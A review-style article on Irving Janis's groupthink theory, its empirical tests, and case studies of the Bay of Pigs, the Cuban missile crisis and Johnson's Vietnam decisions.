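| Conditions | A cohesive group; insulation from outsiders; a directive leader; no methodical procedure; members of similar background and ideology; high stress or a recent loss of confidence |
| Eight symptoms | A feeling of invulnerability; belief in the group's own morality; explaining warnings away; stereotyped views of opponents; self-censorship; an illusion of unanimity; pressure on dissenters; "mindguards" who keep bad news from the group |
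| Seven defects | Too few options considered; too few objectives considered; no second look at the preferred option; no second look at rejected options; a poor search for information; bias in using the information at hand; no contingency plans |
| Result | A low chance of success |

Janis thought that groupthink required cohesion, meaning that members like one another or value belonging to the group, but that cohesion alone was not enough to cause it. He thought stress mattered most when members saw little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.

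The symptoms can reinforce one another. Suppose a president tells five advisers that he favours a landing on a hostile coast, and three of them have doubts. Each of the three says nothing because nobody else has objected, and takes the others' silence for agreement. An aide who has heard that the beach is mined decides not to trouble the president with the news. The meeting ends with everyone apparently in agreement, and nobody has asked what to do if the landing fails.

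### Five failures and two successes

Janis built the theory from historical cases. His 1972 book compared four fiascoes with two decisions he admired, and he added a fifth fiasco in 1982. The fiascoes were the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences before the Japanese attack of 1941, the decision to send troops into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs landing, the escalation of the Vietnam War from 1964 to 1967, and the cover-up of the Watergate burglary. The decisions he admired were the Marshall Plan of aid to post-war Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

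The failures all involved groups advising a president or, at Pearl Harbor, an admiral. Later researchers added a few groups whose members jointly held final authority, as a ruling committee does. Esser (1998) describes two of them in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*. The trustees of Kent State University showed nearly all the symptoms of groupthink when they decided to build a gymnasium annexe near the spot where soldiers had shot students in 1970. The jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking worked under most of Janis's conditions but showed none of the symptoms. The researchers who studied the jury credited its methodical procedure.

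Choosing cases because they ended badly makes it hard to learn what caused the bad ending. If advisers censor themselves in 60% of high-level meetings, regardless of the outcome, a historian who studies five disasters will find self-censorship in about three of them. It will look like a cause even though it is equally common before successes. To detect this mistake, the historian has to compare the disasters with decisions that turned out well, and Janis studied only two such decisions.

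Hindsight adds to the problem. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know a group failed infer that it worked badly. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer scored 88 statements from the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and counted twice as many for groupthink as against it. But investigators wrote that report to explain a disaster. Esser and Lindoerfer acknowledged that they had no successful launch to compare it with, and that other theories of bad decisions might fit the statements just as well.

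### Scoring the historical cases

In 1979 Philip Tetlock ran a more quantitative test, analysing public statements by leaders involved in three decisions Janis classed as failures (Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) and both he classed as successes. Leaders in the failures spoke more simplistically about the issues and more favourably about their own side, as Janis would have expected, but contrary to his theory they were no more negative about their communist opponents. Public statements are weak evidence of how a group deliberates, though, because a president who has just sent troops to war has good reason to sound simple and confident.

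In 1989 Clark McCauley asked whether the members of Janis's groups had sincerely agreed. He split the missile crisis into two decisions. He counted the quick agreement that the United States must respond militarily as groupthink, but not the careful choice of a blockade. That made six decisions with groupthink and two without. In the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions he found compliance, with some advisers agreeing in public while keeping their doubts. In the other four groupthink decisions, he found that members had come to believe in the policy. A secret ballot might have revealed the hidden doubts about the Bay of Pigs, but it would not help a group whose members all sincerely believe in a mistaken policy.

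McCauley also counted how many of the supposed conditions were present. All eight groups were cohesive and all faced an outside threat, so neither condition could separate good decisions from bad ones. These cases therefore could not test Janis's claim, but they do not refute it either, because he never said that cohesion was enough. For the six remaining conditions, Aldag and Fuller report that the groupthink decisions had 21 out of a possible 36 (58%) and the two successes had 5 out of 12 (42%). Watergate was the only case with all six. Without it, the groupthink figure falls to 50%, close to that for the successes. Insulation, a directive leader and like-minded members separated the cases best.

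The most thorough study of individual cases is the one Tetlock and four colleagues published in 1992. They covered Janis's seven cases and three more he had suggested. For each historical account, coders did a Q-sort, ranking a fixed set of statements about the group from least to most characteristic of it, as the account's writer would have done. The researchers then compared each ranking with ideal patterns of groupthink and of vigilant decision-making.

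The comparison supported Janis's classification of all seven original cases. It also classed the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink. But President Ford's decision to rescue the crew of the Mayaguez, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, looked vigilant, and so did President Carter's 1980 decision to try to rescue American hostages from Iran. An earlier and more casual account had reported all eight symptoms of groupthink in the Iran decision. That mission was a notorious failure, which could make a writer looking for groupthink more likely to find it.

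Tetlock and colleagues also estimated how strongly the stages of the model were connected. Faults in a group's structure and procedure were strongly linked to seeking agreement, which was strongly linked to the symptoms and the defects. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to seeking agreement. Ten cases are very few for estimating a chain of causes. The historians whose accounts the coders used also knew how each case had ended, and some may have read Janis.

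### Larger sets of crises

Studying a series of crises, including successes and failures, avoids some of the problems of choosing famous disasters. Herek, Janis and Huth examined presidential decisions in 19 crises between 1947 and 1973 in *Decision Making during International Crises* (1987). They scored each crisis for the seven defects, and outside experts rated how the outcome had affected American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more defects tended to end worse on both measures.

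The result concerns only the last step in Janis's theory, from poor procedure to poor outcomes. It does not show that a group's wish for agreement caused either, because a president working almost alone can also search badly for information. The scores also depend on the quality of the histories. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, checked the study against new evidence on the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19, and found serious problems, mainly because the study's sources were incomplete. Herek, Janis and Huth published their own article on that crisis, *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, in the same issue of the journal. If researchers can disagree about how to score this crisis, scores for more obscure ones deserve less trust.

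Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, returned to the same 19 crises to find out what led to faulty decision-making. It was associated with a lack of impartial leadership and methodical procedure, and with groups overestimating themselves, being closed-minded and pressuring members to conform. It was not associated with a recent failure or, contrary to McCauley's finding, with members having similar backgrounds.

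Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, had 21 foreign-policy experts rate the outcomes of a new set of 31 cases from 1975 to 1993. The group's structure and its handling of information both predicted how well a decision turned out, while stress and shortage of time hardly mattered. The last finding fits poorly with Janis's view of groupthink as a way of coping with stress.

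Schafer and Crichlow's book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, extended the analysis to 39 cases from nine administrations. According to a review by Fulton (2010), they considered 37 factors, of which 11 described the situation, and only one of those 11 was statistically significant. With so many factors and so few cases, some results will be flukes; testing 37 factors against two outcomes at the usual 5% threshold would produce about four significant results even if none mattered. Schafer and Crichlow acknowledge that outcomes also depend on the adversary, whose decision-making they did not measure.

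Their account of the decision to invade Iraq in 2003 only partly fits Janis's description of groupthink. They describe the group as "unsystematic, warring, biased, and cloistered away". It had the insulation and poor procedures that Janis warned of, but not the harmony.

These studies still compare American presidents mainly with one another, and powerful countries may get good outcomes despite poor procedure. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) partly addresses these problems. It covers every American case in a standard database of international crises and allows for differences in power and the setting of each conflict. The leader's traits, the structure of the advisory group and the political context still helped to explain the severity of the violence the United States used. So how a president organises advice probably matters, but this evidence does not show that groupthink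 is the reason.

### Laboratory tests

Esser reviewed 11 experiments that created some of Janis's conditions and left others out. To vary cohesion, researchers formed groups of friends or of strangers, told members that their personalities matched or clashed, or offered a prize to the best group. Most of these studies found that cohesion had no effect or mixed effects. Some results contradicted the theory. Carrie Leana found that groups of strangers held back more of what they knew than groups of students who had worked together for 15 weeks.

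Brian Mullen and three colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in a 1994 meta-analysis and found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They did find some signs that cohesion may harm decisions in larger groups when it comes from members liking one another rather than from commitment to the task. This could matter for an inner circle of old friends, but the evidence comes from only nine studies.

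The experiment that came closest to producing groupthink is by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992), in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*. They put 180 students into 60 groups of three and asked each group to advise a factory where an ageing worker was holding up production. To create cohesion, they gave some groups a shared name and had them list what they had in common, while the others listed their differences. To create a threat, they told some groups that a camera was filming them and that teachers would show recordings of badly functioning groups in training classes. Two coders rated the solutions on a scale from 1 to 7, with these average scores:

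| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Cohesive groups under threat did badly, as Janis predicted. But groups with neither cohesion nor threat did equally badly, and threatened groups without cohesion produced the best solutions. The symptoms of groupthink didn't follow the predicted pattern either. Members of cohesive groups felt freer to raise objections, and cohesive groups under threat didn't show especially many symptoms.

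In a later experiment, Turner and colleagues gave some groups under both pressures an excuse for possible failure, and those groups decided better than groups without one. The researchers concluded that groupthink is a group's effort to protect its good image. On that view, fear of looking incompetent together harms a cabinet more than friendship does.

### Directive leaders and poor procedure

The evidence on leaders is more consistent. Matie Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to invite discussion, then gave their groups a crisis at an imaginary school to resolve. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, whether the members were friends or strangers. Esser reports three other experiments with similar results and a fifth with mixed ones. In Leana's study, groups tended to adopt a solution that a directive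 leader had announced early, although their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups did. McCauley found the same kind of compliance in the Bay of Pigs decision.

Having a leader made no difference when Blinder and Morgan's student groups set interest rates, but those leaders had no instructions to push a favourite policy. A leader's personality may matter as well. In one of the experiments Esser reviewed, groups whose leaders had a strong need for power shared fewer facts and considered fewer proposals. Schafer and Crichlow, by contrast, concluded that a need for power helps a national leader who also has political skill and self-confidence. Unlike the leader of a student group, a president may need that drive to get a decision from a divided government.

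Aldag and Fuller raise the more basic doubt that a leader who promotes one option and discourages discussion of others will, almost by definition, have a group that considers few options. To show that this does harm, an experiment must also measure the quality of the decision. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, note that experiments on cohesion and leadership style found no loss of performance. The laboratory evidence therefore shows that directive leaders narrow the discussion, but not that groups decide worse as a result. A narrow discussion does little harm if the leader is right, and leaders in student exercises have few chances to be disastrously wrong.

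Three of four studies somewhat supported the idea that poor procedure is harmful. In one, cohesive groups whose instructions discouraged argument voiced the least disagreement. In another, the worst decisions came from cohesive groups that had no guidance to consider alternatives fully, but this appeared only after the researchers regrouped the participants by how cohesive they said they felt. In the third, groups that had to be unanimous made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority, although Blinder and Morgan's students did equally well under both rules.

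### Whether to keep the model

Researchers published fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in the 25 years to 1998. Aldag and Fuller concluded that no study published by 1993 had tested the full model or produced results wholly consistent with it. Won-Woo Park then tested 23 of the model's predictions in an experiment published in 2000. *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?* (Aldag, 2022) reports that two were supported and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23, so the experiment detected real effects, but most of them contradicted the theory.

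How much this damages the theory depends on what counts as groupthink. Janis wrote in 1989 that practically all the symptoms had to be present, along with the conditions and the defects. By that standard, the model has almost no support outside a handful of historical cases. Some defenders accept a partial set of symptoms. But pressure to agree and confidence in the decision are also common in groups that decide well, so a loose definition makes it too easy to find groupthink anywhere.

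Aldag and Fuller proposed replacing Janis's model with a broader one that uses neutral terms, such as "number of alternatives" instead of "too few alternatives", and allows for political motives. An adviser may stay silent because he wants a promotion or is saving his influence for another dispute, rather than because of groupthink. Their model describes real governments better, but it has so many variables that it is hard to imagine a result that would refute it.

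Others prefer to revise the theory. In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron argued that Janis had described the symptoms of groupthink well but had been wrong about when they occur. Baron thought they were far more common than Janis had supposed, and that they arose wherever members identify with a group, know what it expects them to think and feel unsure of their own judgment. The political scientist Paul 't Hart studied the Iran–Contra affair, in which President Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran, and concluded that groupthink did not require warm relations among members. Strong ties to the leader could produce "anticipatory compliance", in which people do what they think the leader wants without waiting for an order.

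The evidence favours a reduced version of Janis's theory over both the original and outright rejection. Historical scoring and experiments both indicate that directive leadership and poor procedure make groups examine fewer options, and that cohesion is a poor predictor of trouble. Breaking up a friendly team would therefore be a doubtful remedy. Schafer and Crichlow likewise favour balancing cohesion with dissent over reducing cohesion.

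### Why groupthink does not predict risk

In Janis's theory, groupthink leads to decisions with a poor chance of success, which can result from doing too little as well as too much. The Bay of Pigs landing was a gamble, but the commanders at Pearl Harbor failed to prepare, and Chamberlain's cabinet made concessions to avoid war. 't Hart distinguishes collective avoidance, in which a group facing a crisis shuts out the prospect of failure, from collective overoptimism, in which it sees a chance of triumph and ignores the dangers.

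The experiments give mixed evidence on whether groupthink makes choices riskier. In 1991 Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld tested whether accountability reduces groupthink. Esser reports that groups that had to answer for their decisions were less willing to take risks than other groups. That suggests a link between groupthink and risk, although accountability may also make people careful for other reasons. In Leana's study, however, neither cohesion nor the leader's style affected how risky the groups' solutions seemed. In the experiment by Turner and colleagues, cohesive groups rated their solutions as less risky than other groups did (2.2 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), although their solutions were no better overall. A cabinet that underestimated risk in this way could order an invasion or leave a border undefended, believing either choice to be safe.

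The historical studies do not measure choice shifts, so they cannot settle whether groups decide more cautiously or more extremely than individuals. Which way a group errs probably depends on what its leader and members favor at the start. Under a directive leader, the group will spend too little time discussing the case for peace if the leader wants war, or the enemy's plans if the leader wants to avoid war at any price.

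## The Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis

In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy let about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) land at the Bay of Pigs to begin overthrowing Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them in three days. In October 1962 Kennedy and many of the same advisers faced Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and got them removed without a war. Both times the group advised Kennedy, who made the final decision. Janis used the first decision to illustrate groupthink and the second to show that a group could avoid it. Researchers can now check both interpretations against declassified documents, interviews and Kennedy's secret tape recordings.

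### From guerrillas to a beachhead

Kennedy inherited the plan, and its boldest change, from infiltration to a landing by sea, came before his advisers had met. In March 1960 President Eisenhower approved a programme to train exiles who would slip into Cuba and lead guerrillas there, and the CIA aimed to recruit 300. By the autumn, air drops to the guerrillas were failing and Castro was tightening his control, so the CIA began training most of the exiles for an assault from the sea. General Maxwell Taylor, who led an inquiry after the failure, gave this account in a narrative now among the State Department's documents on Cuba. The budget grew from $4.4 million to $45 million by the time of the landing, according to the National Security Archive (2026).

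In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara in a memorandum that a landing near the town of Trinidad had "a fair chance of ultimate success". But they wrote that the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless many Cubans rose up or more troops followed. Three officers then inspected the exiles' camp in Guatemala and put the odds against surprise at 85 to 15. According to the Chiefs' air assessment, the attack would fail without surprise. If both judgments were right, the chance of success was at most 15%. Yet in March the Chiefs told McNamara that they expected the plan to achieve initial success.

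On 11 March Kennedy rejected the Trinidad landing as too "spectacular" and asked for a quieter one, preferably at night. CIA planners worked out three alternatives in about three days. The Chiefs preferred the one at Zapata, the swampy area around the Bay of Pigs, but wrote that none of the three was as good as Trinidad. McNamara overlooked that reservation and believed they preferred Zapata to Trinidad.

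On 4 April Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, to a meeting on the plan. According to General Gray's notes, Fulbright spoke against it, and Kennedy again said he would rather infiltrate the exiles in units of 200 to 250. Colonel Jack Hawkins, who ran the military side for the CIA, replied that such small groups would alert Castro and be destroyed one by one. Secretary of State Dean Rusk opposed the plan, while McNamara and two other officials approved of it. Kennedy postponed the decision.

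The White House aide Arthur Schlesinger had warned in an earlier memorandum that the world would blame the United States for any landing, however well disguised. After the meeting on 4 April, Kennedy asked for his opinion, and Schlesinger replied in writing the next day. He opposed the landing because he thought Castro was probably too strong to be overthrown quickly and a long struggle could draw in the Marines. But he thought the risks of going ahead only "slightly" outweighed those of abandoning the exiles. By 10 April he was advising Kennedy on how to manage the publicity, writing that "when lies must be told, they should be told by subordinate officials."

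At a meeting on 6 April, Rusk asked what the United States would do if the exiles made a serious call for help, but Gray's notes record no answer.

On 15 April exile pilots bombed three Cuban airfields. They reported heavy damage, but photographs later confirmed only five aircraft destroyed. Kennedy approved the landing the next day, with a second air strike planned for dawn on 17 April. That evening his assistant McGeorge Bundy telephoned the CIA to postpone the strike until planes could fly from the beachhead, which would hide the American role. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, and General Charles Cabell, the agency's deputy director, protested to Rusk. He offered to let them telephone Kennedy, but they saw no point. Castro's remaining planes sank one supply ship and drove another aground, and the other ships left with much of the ammunition. Resistance ended on 19 April.

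The plan was a compromise between people who wanted enough force to win and people who wanted to hide who was behind it. Compromise works well enough when setting an interest rate, but a landing fails without a minimum of force. In his report on the failure, Hawkins argued that political restrictions, including the cancelled strikes, had "doomed the operation". Taylor's group was inclined to think that such a small force could not have held out for long, even with control of the air, without a Cuban uprising or open American help. Two of its four members, the CIA's director Allen Dulles and Admiral Arleigh Burke, disputed this. The compromises certainly weakened the plan, but it may have been a bad one from the start.

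### Janis's evidence and the later documents

Janis relied mainly on published histories and memoirs, especially Schlesinger's. For each symptom, the table compares the evidence he gave in an early version of his argument to what documents and interviews have added.

| Symptom | Janis's evidence | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invulnerability | Advisers believed they could hide the American role | On 6 April Kennedy recognised that others would accuse the United States anyway |
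| Explaining warnings away | No example from this case | Officials assumed that a beaten force could become guerrillas |
| Belief in the group's morality | Kennedy moved on after Fulbright spoke, without asking for reactions | Gray's notes of that meeting include opinions for and against the plan |
| Stereotyped opponents | No adviser questioned the CIA's belief that Castro's forces were weak | The Chiefs' air assessment warned that one armed plane could sink most of the invasion force |
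| Pressure on dissenters | Kennedy let the CIA rebut each doubt, and passed over Schlesinger when polling the group | Kennedy asked for Schlesinger's opinion after the meeting |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger reproached himself for his silence | Rusk wrote that he never stated his doubts explicitly in the planning sessions |
| Illusion of unanimity | Schlesinger recalled an "assumed consensus" | McNamara and Rusk misread the Chiefs' view of Zapata |
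| Mindguards | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop objecting, and Rusk withheld three officials' objections | A memorandum against the plan by Rusk's deputy, Chester Bowles, never reached Kennedy |

The later evidence supports Janis best on silence and on warnings that never reached the president. It supports him less well on invulnerability and stereotypes, because several people saw the dangers. McNamara, for example, questioned in January whether so small a force could achieve anything worthwhile. Rusk's behaviour is hard to classify, because Gray reported that Rusk opposed the plan on 4 April, but Rusk remembered keeping his doubts to himself. Gray wrote his notes on 9 May, after the landing had failed, and Rusk published his memoir three decades later.

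### Misunderstanding and political fear

Gleijeses (1995), in *Ships in the Night*, offers a different explanation, based on declassified documents and interviews with people from the CIA, the White House and the State Department. He argues that Kennedy approved the landing because the CIA and the White House each wrongly assumed that the other shared its understanding of the plan. Dulles later wrote that the planners had not fought the restrictions because they expected Kennedy, "when the chips were down", to authorise whatever success required. Gleijeses cites his interview with Bissell as evidence of the same expectation.

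Taylor's group found that Kennedy and his senior officials were greatly influenced by a different reassurance, the belief that the exiles could turn to guerrilla warfare if they lost the beachhead. But the CIA had stopped training the assault force as guerrillas in November 1960, and its officers discussed the fallback only with senior exile commanders, partly to avoid "defeatist talk". At Zapata, Castro's troops could surround the beachhead and cut off any escape. Each side was therefore counting on a rescue that the other had reason to think unlikely. A frank answer to Rusk's question on 6 April might have exposed the misunderstanding.

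However, Kennedy had some warning of what the CIA expected. In January the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told him that existing plans ended with American forces supporting the guerrillas, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*. In February Bundy reported that the CIA and the Defense Department hoped, at best, for a civil war in which the United States could openly support Castro's opponents, according to a chronology from the A-Mark Foundation. Schlesinger warned about the Marines in April. Misunderstanding explains why the planners accepted restrictions they thought dangerous, but it does not fully explain why Kennedy left the question open.

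The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, blamed the agency. He found that it had no intelligence showing that large numbers of Cubans would join the invaders, and that its officials had misled the White House about the chances of success. Bissell's office disputed his findings. The agency was both the plan's main advocate and the main source of information about it. If Kirkpatrick was right, more open discussion among Kennedy's other advisers would have helped only by forcing the CIA to produce its evidence.

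In 1998 the psychologist Roderick Kramer reviewed the newer evidence on this decision and on Vietnam, and concluded that Janis had exaggerated the wish for group harmony and neglected politics. In Kramer's account, Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences and wanted above all to avoid a loss that would damage his reputation. The documents show why cancelling looked like such a loss. Kennedy had criticised Eisenhower's administration for being passive towards Cuba, and the exiles could not stay in Guatemala much longer. If they disbanded, people would soon learn that he had called off an attempt to remove Castro. Bowles saw the danger of this reasoning and, in his memorandum (reproduced by the Teaching American History in Maryland Program), urged Rusk not to proceed "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop".

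Kramer explains well why Kennedy wanted to use the exiles. But a president worried about his reputation had good reason to find out whether they could survive a defeat, and political calculation alone does not explain why Kennedy didn't. Janis's account of advisers withholding their objections helps explain this. His claim that cohesion kept them silent is weak, since Rusk recalled that many of the advisers were strangers to one another and to Kennedy. The political scientists Eric Stern and Bengt Sundelius have since built a separate theory, newgroup syndrome, on such unfamiliarity. The evidence supports roughly what Gleijeses himself allows for, "a certain amount of groupthink".

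### Whether the advisers made Kennedy bolder in 1961

*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) suggests that Kennedy's advisers developed a "runaway norm", in which each tried to outdo the others in extreme action against the enemy. This would be group polarization driven by social comparison. The record of the White House meetings does not fit this explanation well, because Kennedy and the State Department kept pressing for a smaller and less visible operation. The operation's expansion in 1960 fits better, but the CIA also had a practical reason for it, since its guerrilla campaign was failing.

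Kennedy still approved a bolder plan than he said he wanted. On 4 April he preferred small infiltrations, but twelve days later he authorised a landing by the whole force. According to the press report *Kennedy View on Cuba Aired*, Schlesinger later said that Kennedy had grown more sceptical as he questioned the planners, and had claimed in March to think about the invasion "as little as possible". This suggests that his advisers, particularly the CIA, pushed him towards risk. But it isn't a measured choice shift, because nobody recorded what Kennedy would have chosen before the CIA first briefed him. His caution was also mostly about exposing the American role, which led him to accept greater military risk.

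### The Executive Committee in 1962

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that photographs from a spy plane showed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He called together a group of officials that became known as the Executive Committee, or ExComm, and secretly taped many of its meetings.

Janis admired how this group worked. In *Book reviews of Essence of Decision*, Ermarth summarises Janis's account: members encouraged dissent and reopened decisions, the meetings kept changing setting, and Kennedy stayed away from some discussions to avoid intimidating his subordinates. Members also split into teams that wrote rival plans for an air strike and a blockade, then criticised each other's work. In 1961, by contrast, the CIA had presented its own plan and answered the objections to it. Officials had also handed out papers at the start of meetings and collected them at the end, which left little chance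 to study them.

On the tapes of the first day, Kennedy and most of his advisers assume that the United States will bomb at least the missile sites, and they argue mainly about how many other targets to hit. McNamara raised the idea of a blockade that evening. Over the next two days the air strike came to look worse. Military planners wanted a much larger attack because they could not promise that a small one would destroy every missile. George Ball, Rusk's deputy by then, and Robert Kennedy compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Late on 18 October the president dictated a note that opinion had moved from an air strike to a blockade. On 19 October the Joint Chiefs urged him to attack, but he chose the blockade the next day and announced it on 22 October.

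Since most members began by favouring an attack, the polarization experiments would have predicted a shift further towards one. But some members disagreed early on, and close study showed that a small, safe air strike was probably not available. Fear may also have restrained the group. Ermarth notes that Janis mentioned the threat of nuclear war, in passing, as a possible reason why groupthink did not take hold. Similarly, in experiments by Wolf and colleagues, groups competed no more than individuals when a clash would leave both sides with very little. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of better procedure from those of greater danger and the memory of 1961.

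The tapes partly support McCauley's view that the early agreement on a military response was itself groupthink. On the first day McNamara said he thought the missiles did not alter the military balance, and Kennedy wished aloud that he had said a month earlier that he didn't care about them. These remarks gave the group an argument for a purely diplomatic response, but it did little to pursue it. Kramer's point about reputation explains the narrow range of options at least as well as a wish to agree does, because Kennedy had publicly warned in September that offensive missiles in Cuba would raise "the gravest issues".

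Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, goes further than McCauley and argues that ExComm relied on false premises throughout. Its members linked the missiles to a Soviet plan against West Berlin, but she thinks Moscow was responding to American missiles in Turkey and covert operations against Cuba. She also disputes that dissent was safe. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted a peaceful settlement without a blockade, and the White House smeared him as an appeaser.

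### The missiles in Turkey

On 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey in return for the Soviet Union removing its own from Cuba. Kennedy says repeatedly on the tapes that most people will think this a fair trade. Most of his advisers objected that it would betray Turkey and damage the Western alliance. The same day, a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. ExComm had earlier agreed to bomb a missile site if this happened, but Kennedy did not order the strike.

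That evening President Kennedy settled the matter with a few advisers, without the full group. Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would leave Turkey within months if Moscow kept the promise secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Rusk disclosed in 1987 that the president had also prepared a way to accept a public trade through the United Nations if the private offer failed. A week earlier, Stevenson had proposed giving up the missiles in Turkey, and the president had rejected the idea.

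ExComm was therefore more cautious than Kennedy early in the crisis and bolder near its end. Had he decided alone on 16 October, he would probably have ordered an air strike, but he listened to the group, and the discussion gave him time and reasons to change his mind. By 27 October he was more willing to compromise than most of the group. If ExComm had been a ruling committee deciding by majority vote that day, it would probably have rejected the trade, but Kennedy had sole authority to decide and could restrain the group.

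Most members of ExComm, including Vice President Lyndon Johnson, did not learn of the secret promise at the time. Johnson became president thirteen months later with reason to believe, wrongly, that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down.

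## Escalation in Vietnam and Johnson's Tuesday lunches

When Lyndon Johnson succeeded Kennedy in November 1963, fewer than 20,000 American military personnel were in South Vietnam, helping its government fight communist guerrillas (the Viet Cong) and their backers in North Vietnam. The number peaked at more than 540,000, according to *This Day In History*. Johnson made many of the decisions behind that increase over lunch with a few officials, usually on Tuesdays. Janis counted the escalation among the fiascoes he studied. It is a harder test of his theory than the Bay of Pigs because Johnson's advisers made decisions for years and could see how each earlier one had turned out.

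### Who came to lunch

Johnson avoided the National Security Council, the formal advisory body that Congress created in 1947, because its meetings were large and, he said, leaked "like sieves". At first he wanted only Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, at the lunches. The official *History of the National Security Council, 1947-1997* counts 27 lunches between February and September 1964 and about 160 over the whole presidency, but Smith (1988) dates the first lunch to August 1964. Johnson later added his press secretary, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Walt Rostow replaced Bundy in 1966, and Clark Clifford replaced McNamara in 1968.

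The council dealt mainly with future problems, while the lunches dealt with what Johnson had to decide at once, often including which targets to bomb in North Vietnam. At a lunch in 1965, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*, McNamara reported that the Joint Chiefs wanted to hit missile sites and airfields in previously off-limits areas around Hanoi and near the Chinese border. He and Rusk advised against it. At a lunch in 1968, according to the office's notes, the president's advisers discussed two railway bridges and a siding.

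Few records of the early lunches exist. Ben Read, who ran the State Department's secretariat, told journalists in May 1967 that nobody took notes and that Rusk told him only the results. The interview notes, in the National Security Archive's *The Tuesday Lunch* (1967), also mention forgotten agenda items. An aide, Tom Johnson, began taking regular notes that July, and the LBJ Library's *Tom Johnson's Notes of Meetings* (2024) lists his notes of about 45 lunches. Historians therefore know least about the lunches of 1964 and 1965, when policy changed most, and have to rely on records of bigger meetings.

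The secrecy also caused mistakes. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and the State Department's senior official for East Asia, suggested in the same interviews that an air raid on Hanoi in December 1966 had surprised him and Rusk. The raid interfered with a secret attempt to open peace talks through Warsaw.

### From reprisals to a land war

In August 1964, after reports of attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam. The New York Times reported from the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, that his officials needed less than six hours' notice because they had listed targets in May. In a February 1965 memorandum, reproduced by the historian KC Johnson, McGeorge Bundy proposed a campaign of "sustained reprisal". He wrote that the policy would be worth it "even if it fails", partly because nobody could then say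 that the United States had not done all it could.

Sustained bombing began in March, and Marines landed to guard an air base. By mid-May there were 47,000 American troops in the country. On 7 June their commander, General William Westmoreland, cabled that the conflict was "moving to a higher level" and that the South Vietnamese army was struggling (McNamara and VanDeMark, *In Retrospect*). McNamara visited Saigon and on 20 July recommended a force of about 175,000 that year, with perhaps 100,000 more in early 1966 (Vassar College, *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson*).

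On 28 July Johnson announced an increase from 75,000 to 125,000 troops (Keough, *Explaining the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, 1965 Decisions*, 1984). Privately he had agreed to send another 50,000 before the end of the year. McNamara wanted him to raise taxes and call up the reserves, but he refused. *'I Made Mistakes'* (2019) describes this refusal as the start of a rift between the two men. The historian Fredrik Logevall, in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam*, warns against treating July as the moment of decision, since the war was already under way.

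### Janis's account of the inner circle

Janis described the lunch group as a loyal circle whose members shared responsibility for earlier decisions and protected one another's confidence in them. He drew on James Thomson, a former White House official, who thought the group had tamed its doubters by giving them a recognised role. George Ball, the under secretary of state, was the accepted opponent of the war. After hearing him, colleagues could feel they had considered the other side, and Ball could feel he had done his duty. Those with more serious doubts left. Ball resigned in September 1966. McNamara told Johnson in May 1967 that the United States should limit its forces and seek a political settlement, and in November Johnson announced that McNamara was moving to the World Bank.

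Read's interview supports part of this. He said the members were tired and so comfortable together that bringing in other people and other choices was "an effort and a complication". He thought Johnson had been safer when McGeorge Bundy and the press secretary Bill Moyers were passing on junior officials' objections. Rostow, who succeeded Bundy, was much more of an advocate. But the interview notes also record that McNamara hated Rostow, and Read insisted that members changed sides from one issue to the next. The range of advice did narrow after 1966, but mostly because of who left and who replaced them, and little because of affection among those who stayed.

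### Had Johnson already decided?

In *Planning a Tragedy*, the political scientist Larry Berman placed responsibility for the war on Johnson himself. According to Kirkus Reviews (1982), he reconstructed the July 1965 meetings from newly declassified papers. In Berman's reading, Johnson had largely made up his mind beforehand and used the meetings to build consent. A chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a* supports this reading. On 17 July, while McNamara was still in Saigon, his deputy cabled that the president had approved the plan to send 34 American battalions.

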